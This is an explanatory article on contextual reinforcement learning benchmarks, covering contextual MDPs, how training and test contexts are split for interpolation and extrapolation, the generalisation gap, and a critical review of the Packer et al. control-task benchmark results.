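# Contextual reinforcement learning benchmarks: how training and test contexts are separated and what ground-truth context features reveal

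## Contexts, context features and why a policy may need them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much of the field's research trains and tests a program in the same environment. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how the program would cope with a slightly different one. Contextual reinforcement learning studies families of environments, such as the same robot with heavier loads or the same junction with more traffic. A contextual benchmark describes each environment in a family by explicit properties, such as gravity or friction, so researchers can choose which versions a program trains on and which it meets only in the final test.

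The cart-pole, a standard teaching problem, illustrates the basic terms. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the learning program, called the *agent*, has to keep the pole upright. At each step the agent reads the *state*. In the version from Gymnasium, a widely used software library, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent picks one of two *actions*, a push to the left or a push to the right, and receives a *reward* of 1 for every step taken. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, which is at most 500 in this task. (Where a task has no fixed end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite.) A *policy* is the rule that turns states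 into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and the agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Such a problem is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the whole state of a known MDP gains nothing from remembering the past.

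Now let the pole length change from one episode to the next. None of the four numbers records it, yet it governs how the pole falls. In the equations that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) use in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, the pole's angular acceleration is

(g sin θ − v cos θ) / (l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M)), with v = (f + m l ω² sin θ) / M,

where θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, l its length, m its mass, M the mass of cart and pole together, g gravity and f the push. When the pole is momentarily at rest, ω is zero and l appears only in the denominator, so doubling the length halves the acceleration. Two episodes can show the agent the same four numbers, and the same push will lead to different next states.

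### The contextual MDP

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formally defines this situation. Its motivating example is a website visitor whose age, location or device affects how they respond to a page, stays the same during the visit, and is often unknown to the site. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts C, a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that maps each context c to an MDP with those same states and actions but its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution.

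The *context* determines which version of the environment the agent faces. A *context feature* is one named component of the context, such as pole length, and an *instance* is the single environment that results from fixing the whole context. The *ground-truth context* is the set of values the simulator used, rather than an estimate of them.

Hallak and colleagues argued against adding the context to the state and keeping an ordinary MDP. A visitor's age does not change during a visit, so the enlarged model splits into separate chains of states with no path between them, and they objected that it also generalises less well. They set aside the case where the agent sees the context because they considered it simpler, and studied hidden contexts drawn from a small set. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) extended the definition to contexts that vary continuously,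 such as the length of a pole.

The version in the survey by Kirk and colleagues is broader. It adds a probability distribution over contexts, p(c), and scores a policy by its expected return in each context, averaged over p(c). Training uses one subset of C and testing uses another. The context must stay constant within an episode, so the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c. This version doesn't specify whether the agent observes c.

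In this version, the context can change the dynamics, the reward, the starting state and the observation, but not the available actions. For example, pole length changes the dynamics, a target's position changes the reward, and the city where a self-driving car sets out changes the starting state. A different camera angle changes only the observation.

Hidden-parameter MDPs and goal-conditioned tasks each cover some of the variation that contextual reinforcement learning describes. In the hidden-parameter MDP of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, only the dynamics vary, and the agent never sees the parameter but knows when a new instance begins. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) later let hidden parameters change the reward as well. In a goal-conditioned task, the goal changes the reward but not the dynamics, and the agent normally sees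 the goal.

### Three kinds of agent

A *context-blind* agent maps states to actions without any information about the context. A *context-aware* agent also receives the true context. The simplest way to supply it is to append the feature values to the state. With one context feature, a cart-pole policy then takes five inputs instead of four.

A *context-inferring* agent must estimate the context from recent experience. On the cart-pole, if gravity, the masses and the push are known, the equation above is linear in the length l, so two successive readings of the angular velocity are normally enough to solve for l in a noise-free simulator. A learned estimator does something similar from a batch of recent transitions, without using the equation.

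Blind agents are usually trained with *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws many contexts at random and a single policy learns across all of them, usually without receiving the context as input. Roboticists adopted the method because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy that works across a wide range of simulated masses and frictions is more likely to work with the unknown real ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) describes randomisation as shaping the training distribution of contexts.

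A blind policy, one that cannot observe the context, has to compromise between contexts. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives an extreme case with two contexts and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 only when the action and context differ. If the contexts are equally likely, every blind policy without memory averages a reward of one half, however long it trains.

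### Three contexts, two actions

A slightly richer example comes from *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CARL, a software library of classic tasks with adjustable features. From a starting state, an agent takes one of two actions and lands in state S1 or S2, where it collects a reward. The paper specifies only what the first action does in each context. The table assumes that the second action always leads to the other state and the third context swaps the two rewards.

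| Context | What differs from the original | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | S1, reward 10 | S2, reward 1 |
| 2 | transitions | S2, reward 1 | S1, reward 10 |
| 3 | rewards | S1, reward 1 | S2, reward 10 |

If the three contexts are equally likely, always taking the first action earns (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4 on average, and always taking the second earns (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7. Mixing the two does not help, because a policy that takes the second action with probability q averages 4 + 3q, which is highest at q = 1. A context-aware policy earns 10 every time by taking the first action in context 1 and the second action in the other two.

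Benjamins and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They call a policy optimal for a contextual MDP if it achieves the best possible return in every context, which is much stricter than requiring a good average. Take two contexts and a policy that is optimal in the first. The policy can keep its action at any state that is never reached in the second context, or where the same action is optimal in both. At states reached only in the second context, it can take the action that is best there. If these cases cover every state, the resulting policy is optimal in both contexts. But if some state is reached in both contexts and requires a different action in each, no policy based on the state alone can be optimal in both. An optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to exist for every contextual MDP only if the policy takes the context as an input.

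This guarantee covers only the worst case. The conflict does not arise if the observations reveal the context, as when icy ground looks different from grass, or if the same action is best in every context. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris regarded cart-pole as an example of the second case, because if the pole is falling to the left, the cart should move left whatever the pole's mass and length. However, they tried only lengths between 0.4 and 0.6, and their remark concerns the direction of the push, so it may not hold over a much wider range. The theorem also does not quantify the loss. Benjamins and colleagues note that a blind policy can do arbitrarily badly on some problems, and they expect the loss to grow as the spread of contexts widens, but they do not derive a rate.

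### Memory in place of a label

The theorem compares policies that act on the current state alone. Suppose instead that the agent in the three-context example can remember past rewards and chooses ten times in one episode, with the context unchanged. It can start with the second action. If the reward is 1, the agent is in context 1 and switches to the first action; if the reward is 10, it continues with the second. The first choice earns 7 on average and the other nine earn 10 each, for a total of 97. The context-aware policy earns 100 and the best policy without memory earns 70, so memory recovers nine-tenths of the difference. The remaining 3 points are lost on the first choice, before the agent can tell which action is best. Hallak and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their analysis. The agent loses some reward in each new episode until it identifies the context, so its total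 shortfall against an all-knowing agent grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that memory can matter even when the agent can see the context. Their agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing, which is the context, and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. After limited training, the agent is still unsure how to label a new picture. Suppose it gives "shirt" an 80% chance and "coat" 20%. A policy that always guesses the most likely label will never label one in five such pictures correctly. The best policy without memory guesses at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, so it guesses "shirt" two times out of three and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. A policy that remembers its failed guess and tries the other label averages 0.2. Context-aware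 agents can have the same problem, since knowing the true pole length is of little use to an agent that has not learned what to do at that length.

Work in robotics and control theory also suggests that policies can benefit from using history. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory coped with more variation in training, and transferred better to a real robot, than policies without it. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, modelled a simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable parameters and proved that transfer can succeed, under mild conditions, with no real-world training data. Their theory also favours policies that use history. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no fixed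 linear controller acting on the current state can stabilise together, but that a controller also using a short stretch of history can.

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of agent in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* Their first task was a simulated pendulum with varying gravity, length and mass, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better. With all three features varying, the context-aware agent averaged −384 over ten training runs and the blind agent −575. The best context-inferring agent reached −382, almost the same as the agent given the true values. The benefit of knowing the context depended heavily on which feature varied. When only length varied, knowing it raised the return from −348 to −160, but when only mass varied, the return rose only from −175 to −148.

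A bad estimate of the context can be worse than none. One estimator, which averaged its inputs, scored −374 on the mass-only task, less than half as good as the blind agent. The second task was a real robot arm pushing boxes, where the true context is unavailable, so only the blind and inferring agents could be compared. When the boxes' centre of mass varied, an estimator that had learned by predicting the next state succeeded in 48% of attempts, against 32% for the blind agent. An estimator trained to reproduce the simulator's true parameters succeeded in 33%, with a slightly lower return than the blind agent's. These robot figures average only three training runs each, so the small differences mean little. Still, the paper's claim that context-aware policies win "across all settings" holds for the best estimator in each setting, but not for every estimator.

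### Widening the idea of context

Nearly all this work treats context as a few physical constants that stay fixed during an episode. In his 2026 position paper, Biedenkapp argues that this is too narrow. He separates *allogenic* contexts, such as gravity or a building's layout, which the environment imposes and the agent cannot influence, from *autogenic* ones, such as battery charge or joint wear, which arise from the agent's own behaviour or internal state. The two kinds also change on different timescales. Allogenic contexts mostly stay constant and then change abruptly, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass, while a battery drains gradually. He would also like agents to consider less physical context, such as a player's role in a team, a water allowance during a drought, or the speed limit that begins at the German border.

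The paper offers a taxonomy and a research agenda but no experiments. The wider notion of context does not fully fit the formal definition. A battery that drains during an episode breaks the rule that context stays constant, and under the survey's formalism its charge would be part of the state. Biedenkapp regards context as relative to a frame of reference. Other robots in a warehouse are allogenic context for a learning agent if they follow a fixed plan regardless of what the agent does, and autogenic context if they react to it.

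## Ways to divide contexts into training and test sets

A contextual MDP describes a family of environments but does not specify which ones the agent trains on and which it is tested on. Kirk and colleagues therefore define a benchmark as an environment plus an *evaluation protocol*, which specifies the training and test contexts and limits how much experience the agent may collect. The protocol can also restrict how a learning algorithm samples the training contexts. Some algorithms choose which context to train on next, which Kirk and colleagues allow as long as the context is in the training set.

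The tests are *zero-shot*, meaning the policy's parameters do not change in the test environments. A policy with memory can still adapt within an episode, as in the ten-choice example above, but it cannot carry what it learns into the next episode.

Researchers can use the same environment with many protocols. With a cart-pole simulator, they could train on pole lengths between 0.4 and 0.6, then test either on new lengths from that range or on poles three times as long. An agent may well pass one test and fail the other, so the claim that it "generalises on cart-pole" means little without the protocol. Kirk and colleagues warn that subtle differences in protocol can favour one method over another, and they ask researchers to state exactly which protocol they used.

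### When the only control is a seed

Many environments use *procedural content generation*, in which a program turns a random number, the level seed, into a complete level. The seed determines everything in the level, from the position of the walls to the number of enemies. Researchers can choose the seed, but they can't use it to add one enemy and keep the rest of the level the same, and seeds 41 and 42 may give unrelated levels. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments, 21 of which generated at least some of their contexts this way.

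Seeds have no meaningful order or distance, so the only real decision is how many to train on. The survey distinguishes three protocols: training on one seed, on a small set, or on all but a few.

Training on one seed and testing on the full range is the most demanding protocol. An agent that succeeded would have learned the game from a single level, but failure would be hard to interpret because that level may lack objects that appear in the others. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that used this protocol, probably because it is difficult.

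With a small set of training seeds, the agent sees some variety in levels but can still score well by memorising them. A much lower score on the full range of seeds shows that it has memorised the training levels. Procgen, a suite of generated video games, normally uses 200 training levels. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with larger training sets to see how many levels an agent needs, a property the survey calls context efficiency.

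Training on every seed except a few held-out ones makes memorising much less useful. A high score on the held-out levels then mainly shows that the algorithm learns the game well. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation, but they would like it to become the default throughout reinforcement learning because it is closer to real use than testing an agent in the environment where it trained.

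With all three protocols, researchers can't tell from the scores alone why an agent does worse on new levels. If it scores 80 on its training levels and 50 on new ones, the cause might be the new layouts, the extra enemies or the colours. To find out, researchers have to label the levels or modify the generator to expose its parameters. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generation with direct control. In MiniHack, a toolkit for grid-based games, researchers can specify the parts of a level that matter to their experiment and let the generator fill in the rest.

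### When researchers can set the features

If an environment exposes its context features, researchers can choose a training range for each one and test inside or outside it. They can also link features, as Kirk and colleagues do in an example with friction and gravity. In some training contexts, friction is between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity is between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a right angle.

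| Test context (friction, gravity) | Friction within 0.5–1? | Gravity within 0.5–1? | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | yes | yes | interpolation: the pair belongs to the training set |
| (0.5, 0.5) | yes | yes | combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | no | yes | extrapolation in friction |
| (1.1, 1.5) | no | no | extrapolation in both features |

The context (0.5, 0.5) combines low friction and low gravity, which the agent has seen separately in training but never together. The test is out-of-distribution because training could never produce this pair, even though both values are within their training ranges.

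Combinatorial tests of this kind depend on the shape of the training set. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. When researchers choose each range independently, the training contexts fill a rectangle, which is convex, so any new pair of values within those ranges also lies in the rectangle. The two lines in the example do not form a convex set, because the point halfway between (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) is (0.75, 0.75), which never occurs in training. Researchers can make the test easier by widening the lines into bands, so that the agent sees both features vary together slightly.

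Kirk and colleagues connect these tests to two ideas from *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which proposed ways to test whether neural networks can combine known parts in new ways. Combinatorial interpolation tests *systematicity*, the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Extrapolation tests *productivity*, the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training. In a block-stacking task, an agent shows systematicity if it can arrange familiar blocks in a new configuration, and productivity if it can build with more blocks than it had in training.

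Recent work still follows this scheme. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses 20 contexts for training, 20 for tests within the training ranges and 20 for tests outside them. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies two features per task, such as gravity and string length in a game where the agent swings a ball into a cup. It has a separate "Mixed" test with one feature inside its training range and the other outside. Its interpolation and extrapolation scores each combine cases where one feature varies and cases where both do, so they don't show whether results differ between the two.

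### Ordered and unordered features

Gravity and the number of blocks in a stacking task are *ordered* features. Their values run from low to high, so test values can lie between or beyond those used in training. Researchers can also leave a gap in the training range, for example by training on pole lengths of 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7, then testing at 0.5. Features such as game mode or colour scheme are usually *unordered*. No value lies between two game modes, so an agent can interpolate only when a familiar mode appears in a new combination with other features.

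Kirk and colleagues use this distinction to rank tests by difficulty. They expect interpolation along ordered features to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered features, extrapolation along ordered features, and finally extrapolation to unordered values the agent has never seen. Tests also get harder when more features require extrapolation or appear in new combinations, and when training covers narrower ranges or fewer contexts. More practice in the same contexts helps only up to a point, because it adds little variety.

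This is a partial ranking that doesn't establish whether a small step outside the training range in three features is harder than a large step in one. Kirk and colleagues base it on argument rather than measurement. They are more definite about extrapolation in general. They see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to behave correctly at feature values it has not seen in training, and think success will require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how the environment varies, or adaptation during the episode.

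### What happens with ten features

The categories are easy to apply with two features but become much less informative as more are added. Suppose training covers the middle 80% of each feature's range and test contexts are sampled uniformly from the full ranges. With two features, 0.8² = 64% of test contexts lie inside both training ranges, 32% lie outside one and 4% lie outside both. With ten features, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, lie inside every training range. To get back to 64%, training would have to cover about 96% of each range.

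The other 89% count as extrapolation, although on average only two of the ten features are outside their ranges. The label covers both a context with one feature slightly too high and one with five features far out of range. Benjamins and colleagues use "interpolation" more loosely, for tests that lie at least partly within the training distribution. If their rule were applied feature by feature, nearly all of that 89% would count as interpolation, since all ten features fall outside their ranges in only about one context in ten million. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting how many features were out of range, and by how much.

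### Boxes and convex hulls

So far, "inside" has meant inside the box formed by the training range of each feature. Another common definition uses the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them.

The survey mixes the two definitions. It defines combinatorial interpolation by the convex hull, but both of its friction and gravity examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), lie outside the hull of the two training lines. That hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), so friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in it. They add up to only 1 and 1.4 in the examples. A point such as (0.8, 0.8) satisfies both definitions. The box definition matches the survey's examples and is easier to apply, because it needs only the range of each feature.

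The difference between the definitions grows quickly with the number of features. If training varies one of d features at a time, as in the example, the hull fills 1/d! of the box. That is half for two features, a sixth for three, and less than a three-millionth for ten.

Even training contexts sampled from the whole box do not fill it. The convex hull of a finite sample equals the box only if the sample includes every corner, and a box has 4 corners with two features and 1,024 with ten. If 20 training values of one feature are drawn uniformly, a new value from the same distribution falls between the smallest and largest of them with probability 19/21, or about 90%. With independent features, a new context falls within the training range on every feature 82% of the time for two features and 37% of the time for ten. The convex hull of the 20 contexts is smaller still, so an in-distribution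 test can involve extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) made this argument about machine learning in general in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cited a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. They also examined ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the 512 numbers that a trained network computes per picture. When they kept ten of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures, but when they kept 30, only 1% did. Since networks classify such pictures well, they concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to performance.

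*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the hull argument with the common view that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. Real data tend to lie near a curved surface within the larger space, and a new point can be outside the hull but still close to that surface. Networks probably fail on points far from it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) applies the hull argument to whole domains that differ in many attributes, which is closer to the situation of an agent facing new contexts. The problem is milder for most contextual benchmarks because they vary far fewer features than a picture has pixels, but the calculation with 20 contexts shows that it already arises with ten features.

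A feature that never varies in training raises a different difficulty. Suppose friction varies but gravity is always 1. The training contexts then lie on a line, and extending that line never reaches a gravity of 0.9. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the convex hull of the training contexts that still lie on the extended line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, and calls anything off it *hyperpolation*. The survey's scheme would class both as extrapolation, even though an agent that has seen only one value of gravity has no evidence of what changing it does, unlike an agent that has seen values between 0.5 and 1.

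With a single training context, every other context requires hyperpolation. Kirk and colleagues found that benchmarks with one training context and many test contexts mostly tested changes of appearance, which leave the correct behaviour the same. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) addresses the harder case in which dynamics and rewards change. In place of data from other contexts, its method uses a linear approximation of how transitions and rewards change near the training context.

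### Distance in parameters and difference in behaviour

Boxes and hulls describe where a context lies among the feature values, not how differently the environment behaves there. In the friction and gravity example, a block sliding across a flat floor slows at a rate proportional to the friction coefficient times gravity. This product ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, half the lowest training value, although the agent has seen each feature value before. At (0.5, 1.5), which counts as extrapolation and is supposed to be harder, the product is 0.75, within the training range. If only braking mattered, this second context would be the easier test.

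*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) uses this kind of relationship. Buckingham's theorem, a standard engineering tool, rewrites a physical system in terms of ratios without units. Systems with the same ratios behave alike apart from scale. For a motor-driven pendulum, one such ratio is the maximum torque divided by mass × gravity × length. The original physical pendulum had a mass of 1.07 kg, a length of 0.37 m and a maximum torque of 1.6 newton-metres. A second had 1.73 kg, 0.44 m and 3.1 newton-metres, and a third had 0.74 kg, 0.31 m and 0.93 newton-metres. The ratio is between 0.41 and 0.42 for all three.

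Pascoa and colleagues transfer a policy between such pendulums by rescaling its inputs and outputs. In simulation, the rescaled policy remained optimal in every matching context, provided that the episode length and reward weights were scaled accordingly. Without rescaling, the policy worked across a narrower range of contexts. How close two contexts are therefore depends partly on the agent, since they may be equivalent for an agent that works with ratios but quite different for one that works with raw measurements.

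The distance between training and test contexts is a convenient approximation of how much performance a policy loses when it moves from one to the other. In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) chose which contexts to train on by assuming that this loss grows in proportion to distance, though they conceded that their own cart-pole curves might not look strictly linear. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called context distance an unreliable predictor of the loss in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*.

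Their cart-pole experiment illustrates why. They trained five policies at each of 400 combinations of pole length and cart mass, then measured how many points each policy lost elsewhere on the grid. For policies trained with a 1.25-metre pole and a 1.5-kilogram cart, the region with losses of at most 100 points stretched far along the cart-mass axis, so an extra kilogram of cart mass mattered much less than an extra metre of pole length. With the measured regions, 31 training contexts were enough to cover the whole grid. They needed 95 when they replaced each region with the largest circle that fitted inside it. Part of that increase comes from a cap they placed on the circles' size, but circles also fit long, thin regions poorly.

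Another weakness of distance is that it is the same in both directions, while the reward a policy loses by changing contexts can depend on the direction. Cho and colleagues give an example with two contexts and two actions, A and B. In context 1, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 0. In context 2, A gives 5 and B gives 8. A policy that always takes A loses 5 when it moves from context 1 to context 2, while one that always takes B loses 8 when it moves from context 2 to context 1. If a user will accept a loss of at most 6, only training in context 1 is safe.

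Even a large difference between two contexts may not affect a policy's return. If the contexts differ only in the dynamics of a state that the policy never visits, its return is the same in both. In Biedenkapp's two-context example, by contrast, changing a single binary label reverses the best action.

Measuring behaviour directly would avoid these errors. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) separates measures that compare the structure of two tasks from measures that compare performance on them. It notes, however, that researchers can compute most performance-based measures only after the agent has learned. Benchmark designers have to fix their test sets before then, so parameter ranges remain the practical choice.

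### Test return and the generalisation gap

Once the sets are fixed, the simplest measure is the average return on the test contexts. Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c, and p_test for the distribution of test contexts. The *test return* is

J_test(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p_test.

In practice, researchers run several episodes in each of n test contexts and average the results. The *training return*, J_train(π), is the same average over the training contexts. The *generalisation gap* is the difference:

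Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

A small gap between training and test scores does not mean that an agent performs well in test contexts. Suppose a cart-pole agent averages 480 points out of a possible 500 in training contexts and 400 in test contexts, a gap of 80. An agent that pushes at random might average 20 in both, a gap of zero.

The gap also depends on how difficult the training and test contexts are, as well as on the agent's failings. If the best possible return is 500 in training but 300 in the test, a flawless agent has a gap of 200. If the test contexts are easier, the gap can be zero or negative even when the agent performs far below its potential. The optimality gap addresses this by comparing the agent with the best achievable return in each context. If the contexts change the reward scale, subtracting test returns from training returns may be meaningless. Pascoa and colleagues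 make a similar point about their pendulums, comparing two policies in the same context but not one policy's returns across contexts with different dynamics.

Definitions of the gap also vary. Cho and colleagues took the absolute difference for each pair of training and test contexts in their 2024 paper, so a policy that improved in a new context would also have a positive gap. They kept the sign in their 2026 paper and cautioned that a small loss does not guarantee good performance in the new context.

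Kirk and colleagues still see some value in the gap between training and test returns. Benchmark tasks seldom resemble the tasks people eventually want an agent to do, and returns depend heavily on tuning. Someone choosing an algorithm for a new problem may therefore prefer one with a modest return and a small gap, because its training results are a better guide to its performance after deployment. Measuring the gap can also draw attention to a method that narrows it only by lowering the training return. Such a method brings no immediate benefit, but it might help when combined with another that raises the training return. This benefit is speculative because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods may interfere with each other.

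They advise judging agents first by test return and using the gap as a supplement, to separate agents with similar test returns or when predictability matters more than a high average. They also recommend using several test sets instead of one and reporting a separate score for each kind of generalisation. A single average would hide the problem if an agent did well on new draws from the training ranges but badly on new combinations.

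## Early benchmarks with separate parameter ranges: control tasks and CausalWorld

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) addresses overfitting in algorithms as much as in policies. A researcher with a simulator can run unlimited trials and adjust an algorithm after each one, which tunes its settings to that one environment. In the extreme case, someone could hard-code the best policy and beat every competitor that actually learns. Whiteson and colleagues called this *environment overfitting*.

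As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues proposed a *generalized environment*, a set of MDPs with a probability distribution over them, which is close to the later contextual MDP. Researchers tune an algorithm on some environments drawn from the distribution and test it on others. Whiteson and colleagues made randomised versions of three standard tasks, with different noise and rescaled observations in each environment. They compared a learner that worked out the range of its observations while learning with one that used a fixed range wide enough for every environment. They tuned both on 25 environments and tested them on 100 others. The adaptive learner did significantly better on all three tasks and roughly matched a learner that was given the exact range in advance. With only one environment, a researcher could have looked up the range, and the adaptive method would have shown no advantage.

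These agents kept learning in each test environment, whereas later benchmarks mostly froze the policy before testing. Whiteson and colleagues also warned about averaging returns across environments, because multiplying one environment's rewards by 1,000 can reverse a ranking of agents.

### Six control tasks in three versions

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark of six simulated tasks. In the four simplest, the agent balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), drives a car up a hill (MountainCar), swings up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) or holds a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). In the other two, it makes a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) or a one-legged robot (Hopper) move forward. Each task has two or three adjustable features that change the dynamics but not the goal. The agent does not see their values.

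Each task comes in three versions. The features stay constant in the Default version. In the Random version, the simulator draws each one from a range around its default at the start of every episode. In the Extreme version, it draws each one from just above or just below the Random range. These are the values for HalfCheetah:

| Feature | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.9 | 0.7–1.1 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.1–1.3 |
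| Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on Default would struggle in Random and fail in Extreme. In an Extreme context, every feature is outside its Random range. For HalfCheetah, the Random range is half the full range of each of the three features, so Random and Extreme each cover an eighth of the possible contexts. No test includes the remaining three-quarters, where one or two features are outside the Random range. The "Mixed" test in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination* later covered this kind of context.

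Three training versions and three test versions allow nine pairings, which the paper condenses into three scores. "Default" means training and testing on Default, and "Interpolation" means training and testing on Random. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three pairings: Default to Random, Default to Extreme, and Random to Extreme. In the first two, the agent trains in a single context, so the score is a weaker measure of how agents trained on varied contexts extrapolate than its name suggests. Because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of its parts is zero, an algorithm that learns nothing on Default can also score zero for extrapolation, however well it performs when trained on Random and tested on Extreme.

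To avoid the problem of reward scales, Packer and colleagues counted successful episodes instead of averaging returns:

- Cart-pole: keep the pole up for at least 195 of 200 steps.
- MountainCar: reach the hilltop within 110 steps.
- Acrobot: swing the tip to the target height within 80 steps.
- Pendulum: stay within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps.
- HalfCheetah and Hopper: travel 20 metres.

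A heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses, and therefore its return, but the 20-metre success threshold stays the same. The drawback of scoring by this threshold is that a robot that falls after 19 metres gets the same score as one that never moves.

### Standard algorithms against specialised ones

Packer and colleagues started with two standard algorithms. A2C learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward, and PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. They combined each algorithm with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns, which should make the policy cope with difficult contexts. RL² uses a recurrent network, which has memory, and gives it the previous action and reward so that it can adapt to the current context.

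Every algorithm trained for 15,000 episodes. RL² kept its memory across two episodes in the same context, and only the second counted in testing. RL² therefore had a practice episode in each test context, which a strict zero-shot protocol would not allow.

The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks and five runs. The RL² agents used recurrent networks and the others used networks without memory.

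| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

The paper's main conclusion is that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. Three of the four specialised combinations did much worse, but EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation score. Its extrapolation score was only about five points below A2C's, with a standard deviation of nearly six points across runs.

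The three weak combinations mostly failed to learn the tasks at all, which is a different problem from failing to generalise. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2% of episodes even when it trained and tested on Default. The implementation probably explains much of this. EPOpt collected 100 episodes before each round of updates, so it had only 150 rounds in 15,000 episodes, whereas A2C on its own updated the policy after every 5, 10 or 15 steps. EPOpt's distinctive rule, which keeps only a tenth of the data, applied only after the first 10,000 episodes and so left about 500 of the remaining 5,000 for training.

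RL² had similar problems. PPO without RL² scored 78% on Default with a memoryless network and 27% with a recurrent one, so the recurrent network caused much of RL²'s poor performance. When Packer and colleagues shortened RL²'s trials from two episodes to one, its interpolation score with A2C rose from 46% to 65%.

Packer and colleagues tuned some algorithms much more than others. In each version of each task, they tried 183 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and repeated the whole search five times. From the values they list, A2C had 36 combinations per network type, PPO had nine and EPOpt with PPO had three. They kept the settings with the highest success rate on the version used for training, so the Extreme contexts played no part in tuning agents trained on Default or Random. However, the Default and Interpolation scores were also used for selection, so an algorithm with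 36 attempts had more chances of a lucky run than one with three. This imbalance makes the strong result for EPOpt with PPO more impressive and A2C's lead over it in extrapolation less convincing.

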